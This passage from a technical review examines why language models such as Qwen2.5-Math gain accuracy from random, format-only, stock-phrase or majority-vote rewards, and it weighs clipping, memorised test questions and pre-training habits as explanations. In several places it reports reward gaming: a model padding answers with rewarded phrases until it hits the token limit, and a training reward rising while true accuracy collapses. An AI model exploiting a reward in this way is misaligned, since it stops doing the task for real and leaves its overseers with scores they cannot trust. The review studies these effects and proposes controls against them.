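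The runs with a reward probability of 0.001 fit drift better than clipping. Only 1.6% of groups contain a reward, or about one of the 64 groups in each step, and the rest contribute nothing. A consistent push from clipping shrinks in proportion to the number of contributing groups, while noise shrinks only with the square root of that number. Relative to the noise, the push would therefore be at most about an eighth as strong as with a fair coin, even if clipping affected the same share of tokens. Yet accuracy eventually rose by about as much as it did with a fair coin.

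Drift alone doesn't easily explain why Shao and colleagues' clipped runs improved so consistently, since it should sometimes move the model away from using code. A small bias toward code from clipping could account for that consistency. Drift and clipping together would fit most of the results from both groups, but neither group tested the combination directly.

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for both parts of the clipping explanation. With random rewards, GRPO and PPO sometimes raised a language model's accuracy considerably and sometimes lowered it. RLOO and REBEL, which don't use ratio clipping, left accuracy flat. On a simple bandit problem, GRPO favoured the options that were more likely at the start, while plain policy gradients didn't. However, the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the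 effect of clipping.

### Whether the settings explain the conflict

The prompt matters a great deal for this model. Shao and colleagues measured its accuracy on MATH-500 before any training with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Instructions from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
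| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Placeholder text alone raised accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The headline gain of 21.4 points therefore depends on using the lowest-scoring prompt as the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

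Chen and colleagues say that the prompt differed between the studies. Their prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and they write that Shao and colleagues left this instruction out. But Shao and colleagues list the same instruction in their default system prompt. The instruction's exact wording or position may still have differed, as may the training software.

Such differences could change the starting accuracy and how often clipped runs succeed. They explain the unclipped successes less well, because each group compared clipped and unclipped runs within its own setup and saw some unclipped runs improve.

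Batch settings could matter more, since they determine how often clipping acts. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per step. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their batch size of 128 counts questions or answers, so their number of updates per step is unclear. If they made fewer than eight, ratios would drift less between sampling and updating, and clipping would have less influence. The clipping rate of 0.1% that Chen and colleagues measured is specific to their runs, and Shao and colleagues give no comparable figure.

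Oertell and colleagues' runs are harder to compare with either study. According to Chen and colleagues, those runs used a different set of problems, a learning rate a fifth as high, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The lower learning rate in particular should keep more tokens inside the clip range, so the large changes in accuracy in the GRPO runs are more likely to reflect noise than a consistent bias from clipping.

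## Why random rewards help some models and not others

Random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, but most other models gained little from them or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. Qwen2.5-Math may have memorised the test questions, it may have been better at mathematics, or its pre-training may have left useful behaviours that almost any further training can bring out. Memorisation probably inflates the gains on older tests, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. The pre-training explanation fits more of the results, although much of the evidence for it comes from a few very successful runs.

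### Models that did not improve

Shao and colleagues repeated their training on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four versions of Llama 3 and two versions of OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public. Rewards unrelated to correctness almost never improved the Llama and OLMo models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every kind of reward except the random one. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the model that gained 21 points, began to improve only after about 100 steps of random rewards.

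Qwen models don't improve on every task, either. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems at J = 0, and it barely changed.

Shao and colleagues think that the other models lack a habit as useful as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. On MATH-500, before any training, they measured:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when answers must start with Python |
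|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

The gap between answers with and without code could exist partly because a model uses code on easier questions. The last column avoids this problem by using the same opening sentence for every question. Like the other columns, it shows that more code helps the two Qwen2.5-Math models and hurts the rest.

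Code can't easily explain why the gains on AIME 2024 mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, though. It should be about equally useful in both years, whereas only the 2024 questions could have been in the model's pre-training data. Each competition has just 30 questions, so the gains amount to three extra correct answers in 2024 and about one in 2025.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for direct evidence that Qwen models had seen the tests. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it continued with the exact remaining words. The share of questions reconstructed in this way was:

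| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing wording of about half the truncated MATH-500 questions. No model could do that by chance, so it must have seen many of them in pre-training. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered only 2.0% correctly.

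A model that recalls the missing 40% of a question hasn't necessarily memorised the answer, because it can solve the completed question in the ordinary way. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when they change the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers. But it stops using code when they retell the same problem as a different story. The model may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of question, along with some of the answers.

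Memorisation also doesn't explain why the model needed training to produce answers it had already memorised. Wu and colleagues point to the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B haven't learned to handle these markers, and adding them lowers accuracy sharply. Training on random rewards mostly restored the accuracy the model had without the template. The template therefore explains much of the gain, but a model could recover from an unfamiliar template without having memorised anything.

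Wu and colleagues rely on the disputed clipping explanation for the rest. They argue that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, whose probability clipping raises further. As support, they compare the wording of the model's answers before and after training on random rewards. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.25 on newly generated arithmetic. However, a confident model will tend to repeat its wording whether its confidence comes from memory or skill.

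Having memorised benchmark questions doesn't guarantee that a model will improve, either. Qwen2.5-7B can reconstruct a fifth of MATH-500, but it failed to learn when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half its training questions.

### Training on newly generated arithmetic

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of five steps each and tested it on another 300, then did the same with expressions of ten steps.

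With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Reversing the correct rewards made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation explains the gains on MATH-500, because better mathematical skill should have helped on the new problems too.

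The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which the model almost never gets exactly right. Ordinary 0/1 rewards made training unstable even when they were correct, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with a graded reward. For an answer a and a reference b, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

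An answer of 8587.5 to the problem above is off by 1.5. It loses the whole half point for absolute error and almost nothing for relative error, so it scores about 0.5.

Random rewards therefore failed on a task where correct 0/1 rewards also worked poorly. Besides being new, the problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they leave little choice of method, so the model may have had no better habit for training to reinforce. A fairer test would use new problems that the model can sometimes solve exactly.

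### Signs of stored answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for retrieval inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on unreliable rewards, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high. In Llama and OLMo, it rose for both the answers and the full text.

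We would expect this divergence if training opened a shortcut from familiar questions to stored answers. But the perplexity measurements come from a model trained on wrong labels, not on random rewards. Wrong labels taken from the model's own answers carry information, so they might change the model differently.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how often the untrained model answered correctly. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge, worked better than copying the output of the attention heads. Accuracy stayed high for copies up to layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval. But copies from earlier layers also worked well, so these three layers stand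 out mainly because they come just before the drop. Llama showed no similar pattern.

In another experiment, scaling certain neurons in the feed-forward blocks up or down raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests. This shows that the neurons affect the answers, but they could do so by helping the model recall either a method or the answer itself.

The choice of questions is a more basic problem. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But a question would also meet this definition if the model solved it by switching from words to code. Finding a distinctive mechanism for these questions therefore doesn't show that the mechanism retrieves answers.

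Their choice of tests raises a similar doubt. They studied MATH-500 and Minerva Math because accuracy on these changed most under unreliable rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed only 0.4% of Minerva Math questions when given the first 60% of each, hardly more than Llama. The model may have seen those questions in another form, but memorisation doesn't easily explain a large change on a test that the model can't recite.

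Accuracy rose slightly even on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so they accept that part of the effect doesn't depend on leaked questions.

### Model strength and chance rewards

Chen and colleagues reject memorisation as a full explanation because they also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They propose a reward-misalignment model, in which random rewards do harm by reinforcing wrong answers. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer earn a reward by chance, and training is more likely to improve it. This fits their finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with random rewards on the DeepScaleR questions than on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

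Assigning rewards by coin toss causes errors in both directions. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. If 12 are correct, on average two wrong answers get a reward and six correct ones don't. If only four are correct, six wrong answers get a reward and two correct ones don't. Both cases average eight errors, and GRPO penalises unrewarded correct answers just as it reinforces rewarded wrong ones.

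The overall disturbance can be measured by adding up the rewards of the correct answers after subtracting the group mean. With a fair coin, this sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of

√(G·s(1 − s))/2

For G = 16, this value is 1.0 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10% or 90%. Random rewards therefore disturb a strong model less than an average one, but the same is true of a very weak model. Because the average is zero at every pass rate, a smaller disturbance can explain why a model avoids harm but not why it improves.

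Starting accuracy also predicts the results poorly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.8%, but only the Qwen model improved with random rewards. The two models may have differed more on the training questions than on this test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already received further training, gained only marginally when Wu and colleagues gave it random rewards. If stronger models simply benefited more, it should have gained more than the base model.

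The gains on other models are less independent of Qwen than they seem, because the Qwen team also makes QwQ. That leaves Llama as the only outside family. Chen and colleagues' experiments included distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled Llama could have learned ways of reasoning that the ordinary Llama models in Shao and colleagues' experiments lacked.

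### The same answers and coin tosses for two checkpoints

Model families differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate which difference matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. The model, OLMo-2-1124-7B, was trained first mostly on web text and then, in a shorter phase called mid-training, on selected, more task-focused material.

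Mao and colleagues think that random rewards reveal what a model can almost do already. They call this reachability, and define it as the highest average score a model can reach from a given starting point with a permitted kind of training and a fixed budget. Two models with the same score can differ in reachability. For example, two checkpoints both solved 3.5% of arithmetic word problems, but after training on correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

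The main experiment compared the last checkpoint of pre-training with the first checkpoint of mid-training, which had trained on another 5 billion tokens. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, which the researchers saved and rewarded by coin toss. They then trained each checkpoint on each set. When trained on the same set, both checkpoints saw the same answers and rewards, so a difference between them couldn't come from how many wrong answers earned a reward.

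There were 16 runs for each combination, with 500 updates per run. The last column leaves out the best run and follows from the published averages:

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Best final score | Average gain | Average gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
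| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

With answers from the pre-training checkpoint, a single run of the mid-training checkpoint accounts for almost the whole difference between the learners. Its other 15 runs gained 0.4 points on average, hardly more than the weaker learner's 0.2. The difference is much more reliable with answers from the mid-training checkpoint, where the mid-training learner gained 11.7 points and the weaker learner gained 2.3.

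The source of the answers matters too. The mid-training checkpoint gained three times as much from its own answers as from its predecessor's. Mao and colleagues accept that Chen and colleagues' account may explain this part of the result.

They argue, however, that current performance alone can't explain the contrast between learners. The averages don't quite establish that. With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, both learners roughly doubled their score, one from 2.5% to 5.4% and the other from 13.5% to 27.2%. A small, fixed increase in log-odds raises a pass rate s in proportion to s(1 − s), which is 4.8 times as large at 13.5% as at 2.5%. The measured gains differ by a factor of 4.7, so the starting scores alone might produce the gap, even if both checkpoints responded equally to training. This is only a rough calculation, because each score averages questions of different difficulty.

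### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues repeated the usual form of training, in which the model learns from its own fresh answers, on checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's development. They generated the arithmetic word problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They describe three stages:

- Early in pre-training, the model is dormant. After 34 billion tokens, it gained 0.4 points from correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones.
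- Later, it becomes receptive. At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3.
- In mid-training, it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught. After 5 billion more tokens, random rewards added 26.8 points.

The jump from 4.3 to 26.8 points after so little extra training is the best evidence that the gains depend on what a model learned before. It also shows that random rewards can help without leaked test answers. But mid-training material may well include similar word problems, which could have made the model familiar with this kind of question and the expected way of answering it.

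Mao and colleagues tested twelve mid-training checkpoints and found that the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three checkpoints gained more than ten points. The experiment with identical answers used the checkpoint with the largest gain, so it probably overstates how much a typical mid-training checkpoint would respond.

The timing also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, training on correct rewards took the model to 97.5% on questions about invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. On Python problems, correct and random rewards began to help at about the same time, in mid-training. OLMo-3-7B went through similar stages on arithmetic, but the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B gained little from random rewards at any checkpoint tested.

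This may reconcile the study with Shao and colleagues' flat results for OLMo2-7B. They trained the finished base model on competition mathematics, which is much harder for it than grade-school arithmetic. A model might have useful habits it can draw on for one task but none for the other.

### Averages and best runs

Mao and colleagues often illustrate their findings with the best run, such as the one that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which exaggerates the effect of random rewards. If random rewards had no average effect but final scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 16 runs would still gain about 18 points, and the best of 32 about 21. A checkpoint whose scores vary more would appear to have more potential even if its average stayed the same.

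Finding the best run also requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that the coin tosses contain no information about correctness, but a researcher who picks the run with the highest accuracy adds some. Picking one run of 16 adds at most four bits, far less than thousands of correct rewards would, but enough to make random drift look like a gain. Mao and colleagues' own definition rules out picking runs this way, since it requires every decision about selection and stopping to be independent of the checker. It also defines reachability by the average over runs, so the averages are the relevant figures.

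Some comparisons of best runs are also uneven. On the three checkpoints that illustrate the stages, Mao and colleagues used four random seeds for correct rewards and eight for random rewards, so random rewards had more chances to reach a high maximum.

Averaged over runs, random rewards still have a real effect at some checkpoints, but the effect varies widely between runs. Of the eight runs that averaged a gain of 26.8 points, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have changed by between −6 and +3.5 points on average. Random rewards seem either to lead this checkpoint to a much better way of answering or to leave it roughly where it was. This resembles the drift that may explain the successful unclipped runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

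### Prompts without a question

Mao and colleagues also trained a mid-training checkpoint on prompts that contained no math problem. One version kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step but replaced the question with random tokens, and in the other the whole prompt was random. They used coin-toss rewards with 32 seeds for each version and tested the model on real problems.

The checkpoint started at 20.5%. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Both figures cover 32 runs, so choosing the best run can't by itself explain the difference. The instruction clearly widened the range of outcomes, but the instruction's effect on the average is less certain because 68.5% is only the best run's score.

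Neither version has correct answers to retrieve or wrong ones to reward by accident, so memorised training questions and the model's pass rate on them can't explain the difference. More likely, the instruction makes the model write in the style of a mathematical solution, and random rewards then change that style in ways that carry over to real problems.

The change may be superficial. The instruction also tells the model to put its final answer on a separate line in a set format, so part of the gain could come from formatting answers correctly. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. Measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, would help test this, because greater reliability alone should raise the success rate of single attempts much more than pass@k for large k.

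### How few models researchers have tested

The evidence on model families is still limited. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi don't settle why random rewards produce gains, because the competing studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping.

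If a Qwen model can gain 21 points on MATH-500 from coin-toss rewards, a similar gain from a noisy checker may be little evidence that the checker works. This is less of a problem for Lv and colleagues' flipped-reward experiment, because training failed when 50% of rewards were flipped. Shao and colleagues now recommend a run with random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. Newer Qwen models still need these controls, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorised test questions in Qwen3-8B.

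## Rewarding format, stock phrases or the model's own agreement

A program can reward an answer for its format, for containing certain phrases, or for agreeing with the model's other answers, without using an answer key to check whether it is correct. Any improvement must then come from abilities the model already had, so these rewards are useful controls for experiments with noisy checkers. They often raise scores a lot at first, although part of the apparent gain comes from starting scores that understate the model's ability.

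### Rewarding a boxed answer

Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that had something inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that usually marks a final answer. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 71.4% on MATH-500 in 150 steps, then fell to 63.2% by step 300. With random rewards, it scored lower at step 150 (65.0%) but higher at step 300 (70.8%).

Better formatting could explain most of the final gain. Before training, only 78.9% of the model's answers were in a readable format. If the rest had been readable and equally accurate, the score would have been 62.6%.

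The peak at step 150 has another explanation, mostly the model's switch from words to code. The share of answers with Python code rose from 65% to 93%. The model solved 110 more questions than before training, and questions where it had switched from words to code accounted for 83 of the 110. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers without Python, the gain disappeared. The original format reward ignores code, but it would still favour code if answers with code ended in a box more often.

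The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with the format reward. OLMo2-7B stayed about the same, and its fine-tuned version, OLMo2-7B-SFT, got worse. That version writes code in nearly every answer and is less accurate when it does. It gained 8.9 points when the reward also required answers without Python.

### A format reward for a small model

Hou trained OLMo-2 1B with a format-only reward on the same grade-school problems as in the flip experiments. The share of answers in the required format reached 97%. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and to 22.5% in the other. These gains were 30% and 16% of the gain from correct rewards.

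Better formatting can explain little of this gain. With Hou's prompt, which included three worked examples, the untrained model already used the right format 94.2% of the time. Perfect formatting would have added about one point.

The rest may come from sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely. Hou calculated these gains from answers sampled at random from the model's distribution. On a separate set of questions, the untrained model scored 21.4% when sampled but 42.3% when it always chose its most likely next token. Sharpening alone could therefore double a model's sampled accuracy. Correct rewards added 26 points to sampled accuracy on the test questions, but only about 10 points on the separate set when the model chose its most likely tokens, so much of their gain may also come from sharpening.

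Hou warns against evaluating a model with its training reward. An early version of the evaluation did this, and for all 80 steps it recorded the format rate, close to 100%, as the model's accuracy.

### Starting scores that are too low

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5% on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' experiment and 41.6% in Shao and colleagues'. Lv and colleagues counted only boxed answers, and the prompts differed too, so the lower score probably reflects how the model presented its answers more than its mathematical ability.

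The choice of baseline changes how large the gains look. Correct rewards took Lv and colleagues' model to 75.85%, a gain of 71 points from their baseline but 34 points from Shao and colleagues'. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, training still produced 95% of the gain measured from Lv and colleagues' baseline and 89% of the gain measured from Shao and colleagues'.

Answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes one rule that can affect scores this way. If the key to a multiple-choice question is a letter and the extracted answer isn't, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math searches for a letter elsewhere in the text. A program without this rule could mark the same answer wrong.

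Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They found that many were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured accuracy. They suspect the low starting scores came from poor formatting and answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and a lack of worked examples.

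This critique makes the gains uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures rather than retesting the trained models, whose scores might also rise with a better test setup. For example, after 300 steps of training with the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.2%, the same as the untrained model scored with the SimpleRL-Zoo instructions. To find out whether training added anything, researchers would have to test both models with those instructions.

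*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many studies give trained and untrained models different computing budgets at test time, and that a trained model can gain points by answering questions it would have declined to answer before training.

Even correct rewards can produce gains that have little to do with the content of the training problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.0 points, about as much as with coin-toss rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The model could hardly have learned that much mathematics from eight puzzles, so the training probably changed how it presents answers or which existing methods it uses.

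### Forty stock phrases

Lv and colleagues tested whether rewarding a style of reasoning would work without checking the answer. They collected 40 phrases, such as "We know that" and "First I need to", from the answers of a model trained on correct rewards. Each occurrence of a phrase added 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1, and a penalty discouraged simple repetition.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Accuracy then declined because the model would find the right answer but keep reconsidering it from new angles, reaching the 4,096-token limit before it gave a final answer.

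The reward encourages this behaviour because the model can earn more by continuing to write. An answer with five of the phrases earns only 0.125, and the full reward takes 40 occurrences, or about one per 100 tokens in an answer of the maximum length. An unfinished answer can still earn the phrase reward, whereas it would earn nothing from a correctness reward. The repetition penalty didn't help, because the model varied its wording.

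Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning the model learned in pre-training. The result supports this, but the control isn't entirely free of correctness feedback, because the phrases came from a model trained with correct rewards. Phrases chosen without such a model would make a cleaner control. The phrase reward achieved 92% of the gain from correct rewards if the gains are measured from the low starting score of 5%, but 84% if they are measured from 41.6%.

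### Majority vote

A model can also generate its own labels. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The program rewards answers that match this label, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. Because the method needs no answer key, it can train on the test questions themselves. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024.

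Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of *TTRL*'s labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong label still gives the right reward to most wrong answers. Suppose the 64 answers to a hard question divide as follows:

| Answers | Number | Reward given | Correct reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, which is wrong | 6 | 1 | 0 | +3.11 |
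| Various other wrong answers | 56 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| The correct answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.32 |

The label is wrong, but 56 of the 64 rewards (87.5%) are right. When the label is correct, all the rewards are right. If 37% of questions have correct labels and the rest look like this one, about 92% of all rewards are right (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92).

This question isn't useful for training, even though its reward accuracy is high. The false positive rate is 6/62, or about 10%, and the false negative rate is 100%, so J is about −0.10. Training strongly reinforces the wrong majority answer and suppresses the two correct ones. A checker that rejected every answer would have an even higher reward accuracy of 97%.

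Reward accuracy also falls as the model's answers converge. If all 64 answers agreed on the wrong label, every reward for this question would be wrong. If the answers agreed completely on every question, reward accuracy would equal label accuracy, so in this example it would drop from 92% to 37% even though the labels stayed the same.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can produce a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. Sampling errors can change from one vote to the next and partly cancel, but if the most likely answer is wrong, it pushes training in the same direction every time.

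### Rewarding confidence

Other self-generated rewards don't compare answers at all. They measure how confident the model was while writing, on the assumption that confident answers are more often correct. Self-certainty, the reward behind a method called Intuitor, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary. For an answer y with |y| tokens, it is

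r = (1/|y|) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎))

where x is the question, π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Entropy minimization rewards low entropy instead.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics questions. The rewards failed in different ways:

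| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with a minus sign | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
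| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises a reward that is averaged over tokens. If the reward is instead the product of the token probabilities, every extra token lowers it. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003.

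### Early gains and later collapse

In He and colleagues' runs, majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat correct rewards on three mathematics competitions, but accuracy later fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Growing agreement on labels that were already wrong could account for some of this drop, but it can't explain the fall in competition accuracy. Changing the settings mostly changed when the decline began, and even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

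He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy for a fixed majority label multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). Each round of training moves the model partway toward that policy, so the next vote favours the same answer more strongly. They prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives only that answer. On four problems, they sampled 1,024 answers per step to make the vote reliable. The majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

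Sharpening explains why mistakes become permanent, but not the collapse. If every question kept its first majority answer, the model would end up fully solving those with a correct majority, and accuracy would level off. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 steps. All rewards are right when the label is right, so reward accuracy can't be lower than the share of correct labels. The model must have abandoned correct majority answers too.

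Updates on other questions are the likely cause, because all questions share the same parameters. Results from training sets of different sizes fit this explanation. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. The model also moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 questions as with 32. Small question sets may be safe because the model can fit them with narrow changes, which would help explain *TTRL*'s success on small tests.

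Training on a small set of questions can help even when the labels are wrong. He et al. chose 32 questions on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. The model can't have learned the right answers from these labels, so the gain must come from a change that carries over to other questions, such as a clearer format or greater decisiveness.

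Average accuracy can also hide losses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies questions on which majority voting eliminates the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were gained, while average first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on questions it usually solves but stops solving those it only sometimes got right.

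### Which models benefit

Rahman and colleagues compared majority vote, self-certainty and correct rewards on several models, with 1,024 training questions. Majority vote produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

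The self-certainty result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that this reward was among the slowest to fail. Training length may explain the difference, since He and colleagues compared the five rewards over a single pass through the data. Gupta and Joshi also cite a run in which self-certainty stayed stable for 150 steps, but they consider the disagreement unresolved.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make majority vote work for Llama-3.2-3B. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the base model on correct solutions with the full reasoning written out. The fine-tuned model improved with majority vote, and improved more if it had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't help.

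They attribute this to more faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. That is plausible, but fine-tuning on correct reasoning may also have made the majority answer correct more often. Either way, the outcome depended heavily on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

### Controls for claims about noisy rewards

These results suggest four controls for any claim that a model learned about correctness from a noisy checker:

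| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The untrained model with a good prompt, worked examples and the same answer extraction | The original test understated the model's ability |
| A format reward for the same number of steps | The model only learned to present its answers |
| Random rewards, with several seeds | Almost any training would have brought out the same habits |
| The model's own majority vote | The model only became more consistent |

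The noisy run should beat all four, and a run with correct rewards shows how much improvement was possible. Gupta and Joshi also recommend tests newer than the models. They advise tracking the true reward alongside the training reward, which would reveal the divergence seen in He and colleagues' runs.

On some benchmarks, controls improve scores almost as much as correct rewards do, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of a noisy checker. Shao and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B label their training questions by majority vote and kept those labels fixed. Training on them added 27.1 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so a noisy checker could beat the model's own vote by at most two points.

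Hou's runs with 10% of rewards flipped clearly pass the format control, since they kept nearly all of the gain from correct rewards.

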